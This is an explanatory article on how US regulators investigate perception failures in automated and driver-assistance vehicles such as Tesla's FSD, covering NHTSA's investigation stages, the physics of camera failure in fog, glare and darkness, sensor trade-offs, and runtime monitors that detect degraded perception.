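# How regulators investigate perception failures in deployed automated driving systems

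## Automated driving, safety defects and the stages of a federal investigation

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation based on four reports of crashes involving Tesla cars running the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). In all four crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the car had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility, and in one it struck and killed a pedestrian.

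NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) has long dealt with mechanical defects such as rusting fuel tanks, slack seat belts and steering columns that come apart. A perception failure is more unusual because no part breaks, and the same car may drive the same road without trouble an hour later. ODI still investigates it under the same law and through the same stages as a mechanical defect.

### Perception and the levels of automation

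A perception system is the set of sensors and software that detects, classifies and tracks objects and the road. Cameras supply the raw measurements, and many vehicles also use radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that FSD relies on cameras alone. Trained models turn the measurements into a description of lanes, vehicles and people, and other software uses that description to plan a path and control the steering and brakes. Perception errors therefore affect planning, and the planning software cannot brake for a car that the perception system did not detect.

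Engineers and regulators classify these systems by levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* notes that NHTSA recognises these levels. At Level 0 the human drives, though the vehicle may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both while a human supervises. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its stated conditions, and a Level 5 system isn't limited to stated conditions. In a July 2025 report to Congress, NHTSA applied the term "automated driving system" only to Levels 3 to 5.

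FSD (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are both Level 2 driver assistance systems, which means the human driver is responsible for watching the road for the whole trip. The level indicates little about how capable the software is. People understandably call both systems self-driving, because FSD can complete a trip across a city without the driver touching the wheel, and BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road.

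### Distribution shift

Engineers train a perception system's models on recorded driving and measure their accuracy on other recordings. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use.

A driving model may be trained on images of cars stopped on the shoulder with their hazard lights flashing, nearly all of them in clear daylight. If it then encounters such a car with a low sun directly behind it, the image looks different from those in training, but the correct answer is still that a car is stopped on the shoulder. A different problem arises if the light is perfect but the state has extended its move-over law, which used to protect only emergency vehicles, to any car with its hazard lights on. The model has processed thousands of images like this one, but the correct response is now to change lanes instead of carrying on.

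If $x$ is the camera input and $y$ is the correct answer, the data follow a joint distribution $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. The low sun changes $p(x)$, how often each kind of picture appears. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The new law changes $p(y \mid x)$, the correct answer for a given picture. This is usually called concept shift.

Reduced visibility is mainly a change in the inputs. Training on more images with a low sun may help if the stopped car still leaves some trace in the image. If glare has completely erased the car, training can't recover it, and the system can at best detect the loss of visibility and react in time.

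### What the law treats as a safety defect

US regulators do not approve car models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks later, sometimes much later. For example, Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was already in commercial service when NHTSA announced in September 2026 that it would audit the car's certification (Abraham, 2026, *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*).

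A vehicle can meet every standard and still have a defect. No federal standard sets how well a Level 2 system must perceive its surroundings in fog, so for cars already on the road, NHTSA has to base its case on the defect provisions.

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), a defect "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle. This definition is circular but broad, and the word "performance" extends it to software that runs exactly as its programmers intended. The defect must also relate to motor vehicle safety, which the Code defines as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury in an accident.

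Neither phrase has a numerical threshold, but courts have partly defined them. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a component is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. "Significant" means more than trivial, and the court counted failures that result from misuse an ordinary manufacturer could foresee. Including foreseeable misuse is important for driver assistance, because a manufacturer's natural reply to a crash, that the driver should have been watching, does not settle the question if the manufacturer could foresee that drivers would not be.

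### From screening to a final decision

NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how ODI gets from a pile of complaints to a recall.

ODI screens more than 6,000 consumer complaints a month, along with the data manufacturers regularly send on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and field reports. It also receives reports of certain crashes involving driver assistance under a separate order, the Standing General Order, including the four reports in the Tesla case. Staff set aside complaints about upholstery or potholes and group the rest into issues. Anyone may also petition for an investigation, and NHTSA then has 120 days to grant or deny it.

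NHTSA opens few formal investigations relative to the number of complaints it receives. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints and found that 32,482 needed substantive review. It reports 88 formal investigations that year in one place and 37 newly opened ones in another; the larger figure presumably includes investigations already under way.

To decide which issues deserve more, investigators score each one on a risk matrix. NHTSA's generic version looks like this, with green (G) as the lowest rank and red (R) as the highest:

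| Can the driver detect the condition? | Possible consequence | Frequency 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly or not at all | Severe or fatal injury | Y | R | R | R | R |
| Poorly or not at all | Moderate injury | G | Y | R | R | R |
| Reasonably well | Severe or fatal injury | G | G | Y | R | R |
| Reasonably well | Moderate injury | G | G | G | Y | R |
| Not considered | Minor injury | G | G | G | G | Y |

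Detectability means whether a typical driver would notice a problem from a warning light, chime, strange noise or change in handling. Frequency is a normalised rate, not a raw count. A failure that can kill is rated red at the second frequency level if the driver gets no warning, but only at the fourth if the driver gets one. A perception failure that gives no warning therefore ranks well above one that sounds an alarm, even when the crashes are equally severe and equally common.

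ODI does not have to act on an issue with a red score. Investigators bring the issue to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting and ODI's director decides, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog. The auditors found that 74 of the 182 issues under review in September 2021 had no priority score. They also followed ten of the highest-scoring issues, and more than eight months later ODI was still reviewing five of them, including three with a red risk score.

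ODI also needs no minimum number of reports to open an investigation, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, an older public guide. NHTSA's listing shows that on one day in November 2026, ODI opened one case based on five reports of child-seat clips that broke into pieces and another based on 701 complaints about Honda and Acura engines that would not restart. Screening can also end without an investigation, either because the evidence is thin or because the manufacturer files a recall after talking to ODI. NHTSA regards these early recalls as a success of the system and the main reason there are so few formal investigations.

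A preliminary evaluation (PE) is the first formal stage. ODI publishes an opening résumé that defines the alleged defect and the vehicles it may affect, and sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter that legally obliges it to answer questions and hand over documents. The investigator then judges whether the material supports a finding of unreasonable risk. ODI closed a PE on seat belts in the 2014 and 2015 Jeep Grand Cherokee and Dodge Durango without action because owners could notice the fault, failures were declining and the fault had injured nobody. It closed another, on roof panels that flew off Mercedes cars at highway speed, because Mercedes recalled the cars. If neither outcome looks likely and ODI wants more testing or data, it upgrades the case to the next stage.

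An upgraded case becomes an engineering analysis (EA), which takes in everything from the PE, including the questions it could not settle. Investigators can inspect vehicles, survey owners, commission tests at NHTSA's research centre in East Liberty, Ohio, and send further information requests, including "peer" requests to other manufacturers for comparison. They may do most of this in a PE too, but usually don't. An EA can end with a recall, with a lesser step by the manufacturer that ODI accepts, or with no finding of a defect. The Tesla case became an EA in March 2026.

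If ODI believes the evidence shows a safety defect and the manufacturer has not acted, ODI may convene a panel of NHTSA experts from several disciplines to review the file. If the panel agrees, NHTSA sends the manufacturer a recall request letter. The letter is not yet an order, but it signals that the agency thinks it can prove its case. A manufacturer that agrees to a recall must file a report on the defect and its plan for a remedy, and notify owners within 60 days of filing it.

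If a manufacturer refuses to conduct a recall, NHTSA makes an initial decision that a defect exists. It notifies the manufacturer, supplies the information behind the decision and publishes a notice in the Federal Register. Federal law requires NHTSA to give the manufacturer an opportunity to present its side before making a final decision. NHTSA can then order a recall, and the Justice Department can sue to enforce the order. The manufacturer can also challenge the order in court. While it does, 49 USC 30121 allows the government to make it send owners a provisional notice that explains the alleged defect and the dispute.

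Few cases come close to this point. Manufacturers usually file a recall before any formal finding, and NHTSA calls such a recall an "influenced recall". NHTSA's power to order a recall still affects the negotiation, because both sides know what would follow a refusal.

### Time targets and ODI's record

ODI's procedures allow 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and set a goal of 365 days for an engineering analysis. The DOT Office of Inspector General compared these timeframes, which ODI had last revisited in 2011, with how long investigations took. In a random sample of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, 26 had overrun. The preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days and the engineering analyses for 1,001.

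In a smaller group from 2021, seven of eight investigations overran their targets, and preliminary evaluations averaged 296 days. Some of this apparently large improvement is probably an artefact, because half of the 2021 cases were still open when the auditors counted, so their final durations could only be longer, and the auditors had picked the eight by judgement. Eleven of the 27 older cases were also still open, so the averages for that group are, if anything, too low. The only engineering analysis in the 2021 group was within its target, at 307 days.

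ODI staff blamed the delays on the volume of correspondence, slow internal approvals, extensions for manufacturers and the time it took to word petition denials tactfully. In its formal reply, NHTSA mainly disputed the use of standard timelines. It argued that investigations differ too much for them, that safety work continues throughout a case, and that it sometimes keeps a case open on purpose to supervise a recall.

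This is a fair answer for cases where a recall is under way, but less so for the others. The auditors report that ODI declined to investigate one issue because it had talked to the manufacturer and assumed the company would act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer could not remember the conversation and had done nothing. Slowness is also an old complaint. In 2011, the trade publication Automotive Fleet reported that an earlier audit had found no systematic process at ODI for ensuring timely investigations.

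NHTSA told the auditors in 2023 that it had revised its goals, but it gave no new figures in its reply, so the old goals remain the only public benchmark. Under those goals, the two stages together should take 485 days, but the preliminary evaluation of FSD alone took 517 days.

ODI grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but it kept opening 17 or 18 preliminary evaluations and four or five engineering analyses a year. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) puts NHTSA's total workforce at 554 in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024. ODI may have lost a larger or smaller share of its staff than NHTSA as a whole.

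### NHTSA and the NTSB

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body independent of the Transportation Department, investigates some of the same crashes as NHTSA, and the public often confuses the two. The NTSB reconstructs a particular crash in depth, determines its probable cause and recommends changes to those who could prevent similar crashes, such as a manufacturer, a state or NHTSA itself. Recipients don't have to adopt the recommendations. ODI, by contrast, investigates whether a whole population of vehicles shares a defect, and NHTSA has the power to compel a remedy.

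ODI and the NTSB can reach different conclusions about the same crash. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance system, hit a truck crossing its path near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. ODI closed its preliminary evaluation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. That September, the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let him disengage from driving for so long. These findings are compatible because the NTSB was asking what contributed to one death, while ODI was asking whether the evidence showed a safety defect across the fleet.

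## Why perception fails in glare, fog, dust and darkness

A camera-based perception system can detect only objects that differ in brightness or colour from their surroundings in the image. Glare, fog, dust and darkness reduce this difference or obscure it with noise.

ODI uses "reduced visibility" more narrowly than most drivers would. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, limits the term to conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants or light sources that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. NHTSA adds in a footnote that wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The physics suggests that headlights and exposure compensation have limits.

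### Fog and dust

Fog removes some of the light travelling from an object to the camera and adds stray daylight that its droplets scatter into the lens. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, describe both effects with a standard model known as Koschmieder's law:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

$I$ is the brightness the camera records for an object at distance $d$, $J$ is its brightness in clear air, and $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how quickly the fog removes light. The contrast of a dark object against the fog behind it is $(A-I)/A$, and substituting the formula for $I$ gives

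$$C(d) = C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast without fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes $\beta$ about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 m, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre. A car 30 m ahead keeps about 41% of its contrast, and a car 60 m ahead keeps about 17%. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), the vehicle covers those 60 m in two seconds.

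Software can increase the remaining contrast, but doing so also amplifies the noise. Suppose a stopped car differs from the road by 100 grey levels in clear air. In this fog, the difference falls to 17 levels at 60 m and 5 at 100 m, which may be no larger than the random variation between neighbouring pixels.

Dust follows the same law, but it is usually patchier than fog, so $\beta$ changes along the line of sight. A plume 10 m deep with a $\beta$ of 0.3 per metre leaves 5% of the contrast of an object behind it, the same as 100 m of the fog in the example. A vehicle can drive from clear air into such a plume within a second or two.

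### Glare

Each pixel of a camera sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light it receives, up to a fixed capacity. Once full, the pixel is saturated, and its reading stays the same however much more light arrives. A car inside a saturated patch of the image does not show up. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists strong sunlight as a sensor fault because it saturates the sensor, lowers the signal relative to the noise and causes missed targets.

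Exposure control can shorten how long the sensor collects light. This shrinks the saturated patch but darkens everything else, including the shaded rear of a car with the sun behind it. Many cameras therefore combine a short exposure with a long one. This covers a wider range of brightness, but moving objects shift slightly between the two exposures.

Lens flare is harder to correct because the stray light mixes with the image before it reaches the sensor. According to *PaniCar* (2025), flare occurs when light scatters inside the lens, and its causes include manufacturing imperfections and microscopic scratches from everyday use. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a paper on spacecraft cameras, separates flares, which have distinct shapes, from diffuse glare, which spreads across the image. A light source just outside the field of view can cause either.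 Lens hoods and anti-reflective coatings help. Diffuse glare lowers contrast much as thin fog does, but it also affects nearby objects.

The road can also reflect sunlight into the camera. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports that glare is worst when the sun lines up with the road, that it hides white and dashed lane lines most, and that reflections from a wet road can hide the markings completely.

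Less evidence exists on how glare affects object detectors than on how fog does. *PaniCar* notes that earlier research on flare mostly measured image quality and left its effect on detection underexplored. NHTSA has asked Tesla how far an update called "Direct Photon-Count Capability" mitigates glare. If the name is accurate, the software uses the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail that processing removes, except in saturated pixels, where the raw counts lack that detail too.

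### Darkness

Light arrives as individual photons, and the number that reaches a pixel varies at random. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 photons the variation is 1% of the signal, and a 5% difference between a pedestrian's coat and the road is easy to measure. With 100 photons the variation is 10%, and a single pixel can't reveal the same difference. Averaging over many pixels helps, but a distant pedestrian covers few of them.

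Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs the image, because a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second moves one metre during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second.

Headlights add light, but it weakens with the square of distance, so an object at 120 m receives a quarter of the light it would receive at 60 m. In traffic, drivers also use low beams, which point downwards to avoid dazzling others. NHTSA's assumption that headlights overcome darkness therefore holds only within the beam's range, and a fast vehicle can need a longer distance to stop.

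### From a poor image to a wrong decision

A typical detector outputs a list of boxes, each with an object class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold. Real objects tend to score lower in poor images, and some fall below the threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), an ongoing project, tested this with YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. The project set the threshold on clear days so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. The paper points out that nothing at run time shows that the detector has missed an object.

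Lowering the threshold recovers the missing objects but produces more false alarms. To get back to 20% at night, Taylor and colleagues had to accept between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. They define $\lambda$ as the number of false alarms a designer will accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability $p$ of being real, discarding it has an expected loss of $\lambda p$ and keeping it has one of $1-p$, so the system should keep the box when $p \geq 1/(1+\lambda)$. A designer who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being real, but a vehicle that braked for all of those boxes would be undriveable.

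Some errors build up over time. A tracker links detections from successive frames to estimate where each object is going. If the detector misses a car for a few frames, the tracker extrapolates the car's position, and if the gap lasts longer, it deletes the track. Most trackers then require several new detections before confirming a new track for the car. An automated vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second loses 15 metres of braking distance for every half-second without a track.

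Distance estimates also become unreliable, because a single camera does not measure distance directly. Software infers it from cues such as an object's apparent size, its texture and where its wheels meet the road, and fog weakens several of these cues. The estimates are rough even in clear weather. On KITTI, a set of mostly clear-weather driving recordings, Mohamed and Huang found that a model using a single image estimated distance to within 25% of the correct value for about 81% of pixels, compared with 97% for a model that also used sparse lidar measurements. Vehicles with several cameras and continuous video can probably do better than the single-image model, though fog affects all of the cameras at once.

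### Measured losses of accuracy

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them without further training on real fog, rain, snow and night images from a separate dataset, ACDC. Their main measure, mAP50, combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

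| Detector | mAP50 in clear daylight | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The average overstates the drop in accuracy at night because it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, for which accuracy fell by roughly 73% to 91%. It fell by 22% to 34% for cars and 35% to 49% for people. These are still large losses, but the detectors had not trained on any night images, and a commercial system would normally have trained on many. The baseline for clear conditions also came from a different dataset, so the drops include any effect of different cameras and roads.

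Four of the five detectors in the table lost almost nothing in fog. This result is harder to believe at first, because *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) reports that a camera-based model failed almost completely in fog. Its F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.04, and more than 90% of its output was hallucinated. However, it was a vision-language model, a different kind of software from the detectors in the table, and its training data included no fog. The same system scored above 0.44 in every condition when it used radar instead of a camera.

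Images described as foggy also differ widely in how much they show. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset collected in varied weather, by what the camera could record. In nine of them, snow, rain or fog covered the entire image and no objects were visible, while in 28 it covered only part. A detector may do well in light fog but have no visible objects to detect in thick fog, so an accuracy figure for fog is of little use without the visibility distance.

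### Confidence scores

Falling accuracy is more dangerous when a detector's confidence scores don't reveal it. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of detections scored at 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection research, finds that calibration often fails when the input data change, and that detectors may give high scores to wrong detections.

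Mahin and colleagues used the expected calibration error to measure how closely detectors' confidence scores matched their success rates. They grouped detections into bins by score and averaged the gap between score and success rate, weighting each bin by its number of detections. The error rose from 0.44 in clear daylight to 0.58 at night for DETR, and from 0.20 to 0.26 for Faster R-CNN. For the three YOLO models, the error stayed below 0.03 in every condition and was slightly lower at night than by day.

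Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable. The YOLO models' calibration remained excellent at night, even though they lost more than half of their mAP50. But the calibration measure covers only the boxes that a detector outputs, and an object it misses has no box and no score. A vehicle that monitored only the scores of its detections could miss half the pedestrians on a road without detecting a problem.

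### How well simulated fog predicts real fog

Real fog is hard to schedule, so developers often add simulated fog to clear images with a formula like the one above. Mohamed and Huang did this to images from the Waymo Open Dataset. The mean average precision of a Faster R-CNN detector trained on clear images fell 21%, from 0.335 to 0.264, in simulated fog with 150 m visibility. Training on simulated fog raised the score in the same fog to 0.319.

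The improvement did not carry over to real fog. On 1,140 real foggy images from another dataset, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, and the two trained on simulated fog scored 0.063 and 0.059. All three scores are so low that the test may have been too hard to separate the models, and the images came from different places than the training data. Still, the results give no sign that training on simulated fog alone prepares a detector for real fog. Training on simulated fog first and then on real fog produced a score of 0.261, compared with 0.255 for real fog alone, and this slight gain appeared only after the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold.

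Simulated fog that looks more realistic may not be better for training detectors. Twenty-two volunteers preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog to an older method's in 93% of comparisons, but the older method was at least as useful for training. *SynFog* (2024) tested the physics more directly by filling an indoor chamber with mist and photographing it as it cleared. Images made with the standard formula stopped tracking the photographs as the fog grew thicker, while those from a fuller simulation of the light and the camera continued to track them. *Into the Fog* (2024) reports that viewers of simulated video found patchy fog more realistic than the uniform fog the standard formula produces.

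Simulated fog is useful for comparing two software versions at the same chosen visibility. It can't yet replace a test in real fog, especially dense or uneven fog.

### Camera, lidar and radar compared

Lidar and radar supply their own signals, so darkness does not trouble them, but each has weaknesses of its own.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Saturation and flare hide objects | Mostly works; sunlight adds some noise | Works |
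| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Weak returns and phantom points | Works, with coarse detail |
| Airborne dust | Contrast falls, often suddenly | Weak returns and phantom points | Works, with coarse detail |
| Darkness | Noise, and limited headlight range | Works | Works |
| Stopped car in clear daylight | Usually visible | Visible, with a measured distance | Hard to tell from roadside objects |

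A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice. If fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, the return from a car 60 m away in the earlier example has less than 3% of its clear-air strength. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse, and Mohamed and Huang explain that when this reflection is stronger than the car's, the lidar records a phantom point closer than the car.

Automotive radar waves are a few millimetres long, far larger than fog droplets, so most of the signal passes through fog. *RADE-Net* (2026) compared the sensors in different weather. Lidar, alone or with a camera, performed best in normal conditions, but its performance fell sharply in fog, sleet and snow, while radar's fell much less. Radar was poor at detecting pedestrians and bicycles, partly because they reflect little of the signal. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that radar gives only coarse geometry.

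Weather labels can also mislead. The radar systems in *RADE-Net* scored better in bad weather than in good, presumably because the bad-weather scenes were easier. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) found that lidar detection improved as snowfall grew heavier in two datasets. The falling snow added noise, but cars in the heavier snow returned more laser points, perhaps because settled snow reflects light in all directions.

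Radar has difficulty with stationary objects because of how it measures speed. It uses the Doppler effect, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the sensor. *RaMOD* (2026) gives a stationary object's speed relative to the radar as $-v\cos\theta$, where $v$ is the vehicle's own speed and $\theta$ is the angle from straight ahead. When the vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, the radar measures about −30 for a stopped car in the lane, a sign above it and a bridge in the distance, so their speeds don't distinguish them. A car ahead moving at 25 stands out because the radar measures −5.

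Many conventional radars also measure height badly. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) explains that this makes it hard to tell an obstacle from a structure the vehicle could drive under. It cites test data in which overhead structures set off two of ten automatic braking events. Engineers often filter out stationary returns to avoid such braking. *SAFERad* (2025) describes this filtering as common in object detection and examines how filter settings affect the trade-off between missed objects and false detections. A strict filter can remove a stopped car along with a bridge, which leaves the camera to detect the car. ODI's investigation of Ford's BlueCruise also involves stationary vehicles.

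### The dispute over camera-only perception

Tesla, which removed radar from its cars in 2021, is the best-known advocate of relying on cameras alone. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines cameras with lidar and radar.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a vehicle less safe because their readings conflict. Electrek (2025) quotes him asking which sensor wins if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. As evidence, he said that Waymo's cars can't drive on highways. Futurism reported that this was untrue, since Waymo had been testing there with an employee behind the wheel since 2024.

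False braking under bridges is exactly this kind of conflict, and it is better evidence for his argument than the example he chose. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a simulation study of vehicles that share sensor data, also found that a bad sensor can make a combined system worse. One model that merged lidar and camera data fell to an average precision of 33 (out of 100) in fog. A version with radar and cameras reached 65 in sparse fog and beat a version with lidar and radar. The two scores may not refer to equally dense fog, but they suggest that adding a sensor helps only if the software gives it less weight when its data are poor. *RAF* is one attempt to weight sensors by their reliability.

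Tesla also argues, in a post that NHTSA quotes, that because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, FSD can react safely to strange scenarios "no matter how rare". More data does help. When Mohamed and Huang increased their clear-weather training set tenfold, Faster R-CNN's accuracy rose by about 24% both in clear air and in simulated fog, but it still lost about 21% of its accuracy when moved from clear air to fog. Tesla's models have more relevant data to learn from than that detector did, because a real fleet also records fog and glare, but more data doesn't help where glare has completely erased an object from the image.

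Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues for using several types of sensors. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes him as calling cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for driver assistance. For a fully driverless car that is much safer than a human, he said, safety with cameras alone improves at first but levels off too early. He sees the sensors as complementary rather than as backups for each other. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, sided with Waymo because lidar works where a camera is "completely blinded", Fortune (2025) reported. Farley's point holds for glare and darkness, but in thick fog lidar may fail along with the camera, and radar is the more useful addition.

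Road safety records have not settled the matter. Electrek (2026), a longtime critic of Tesla's claims, calculates from company data that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. Sensors are only one of many differences between Tesla and Waymo, and Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that a statistical comparison is impossible because comparable safety metrics are lacking.

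The physical argument for a second sensor type is strong in the conditions ODI is investigating, because radar still provides a measurement when sun glare or a dust cloud leaves the camera without one. Whether the whole vehicle is safer depends on how well the software combines the two, and on what the vehicle does when it has only its cameras. Dolgov's concession about driver assistance applies to FSD (Supervised), but it assumes the driver knows when to take over.

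### When nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers failures that occur even when every part works as designed. It applies to both driver assistance and automated driving. It leaves malfunctions, such as a short circuit in a camera or a programming error that makes software depart from its specification, to the older ISO 26262, which assumes that a function is safe if it works as designed.

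The newer standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be a performance limit, such as a camera's inability to record a car against the sun, or a gap in the specification, such as designers never deciding what the vehicle should do in a dust storm. The weakness may remain harmless for years until a triggering condition, such as a low sun, activates it. ISO (2022) mentions the optical properties of the windscreen as a factor to consider for cameras, so the insufficiency may lie outside the software.

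ISO 21448's example of a Level 2 highway system involves two insufficiencies: a perception error sends the car on a wrong path, and the driver-monitoring camera fails to detect that the driver isn't watching. Harm requires both insufficiencies and an inattentive driver. ISO classes the inattention as foreseeable misuse and expects designers to plan for it, much as the court in *United States v. General Motors* considered foreseeable misuse in deciding what is a defect. The standard does not define a defect in US law, though the standard and the law both rely on the idea of unreasonable risk.

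When sun or fog degrades perception, a second function, degradation detection, should recognise the problem and warn the driver in time. ODI's letter to Tesla defines the alleged defect as a failure of this second function. A camera's failure to record through fog may be unavoidable, but the vehicle could still warn the driver about it.

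## How a vehicle detects that its own perception is degraded

A vehicle's perception system identifies what is on the road. To detect degraded perception, the vehicle uses software called a runtime monitor, which checks whether the perception system's output is still good enough for driving.

Most monitors take an input, such as the camera image or the signals inside the perception network, reduce it to a single score, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They differ in how they compute the score and in whether they are meant to detect a poor image or a wrong output. These are separate problems because the perception system may still find every car when a corner of the camera is dirty, and may miss one even when the view is perfect.

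### Four outcomes and a threshold

Suppose perception is degraded in 0.5% of 100,000 short intervals of driving. The monitor detects 95% of the degraded intervals and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others.

| | Perception degraded (500 intervals) | Perception normal (99,500 intervals) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 475 true positives | 995 false positives |
| No alarm | 25 false negatives | 98,505 true negatives |

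Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of degraded intervals that set off an alarm, here 95%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal intervals that set off an alarm, here 1%. With sensitivity $s$, false-positive rate $f$ and a degraded share $\pi$, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{475}{475+995} \approx 32\%$$

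Two alarms in three are false, even though both error rates seem low, because normal intervals outnumber degraded ones by 199 to 1. If each interval lasts ten seconds, the driver gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes. To make 90% of alarms true at the same sensitivity, the engineer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.05%.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common degradation is. On a route where fog affects 20% of intervals, 96% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. A test set in which half the images are foggy makes a monitor look far more reliable than it would be on an ordinary commute. The unit of the false-positive rate also matters. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1% per frame means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row delays the warning and helps less than one might expect, because whatever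 caused the first false alarm is usually still there in the next frame.

Lowering the threshold catches more degraded intervals but produces more false alarms. Reducing both missed intervals and false alarms requires a better score. Researchers often compare scores by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen degraded case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, it does not give the error rates at the one threshold the vehicle uses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out the same weakness in average precision.

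### Classifiers trained on labelled images

The most direct method is to train a network to recognise glare, fog and dirt in camera images, using thousands of examples in which annotators have marked the affected areas. On the road, the network labels each pixel or small tile of the image, and the degradation score can be the share of the image, or of the lane ahead, labelled as blocked. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists early examples, including SoilingNet and TiledSoilingNet for dirty lenses and the Glare Detection Network for sun glare.

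Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained nine such networks on WoodScape, a public set of 5,000 images from dirty cameras. The best one labelled 94% of pixels correctly, and larger versions of it did about as well. They also found that the original test was too easy. WoodScape's images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the dataset's creators had put frames from the same run in both the training and test sets, so a network could be tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. Annotators had also disagreed about how severe the soiling was. About 1,375 images had inconsistent labels, and another 685 had labels that were plainly wrong.

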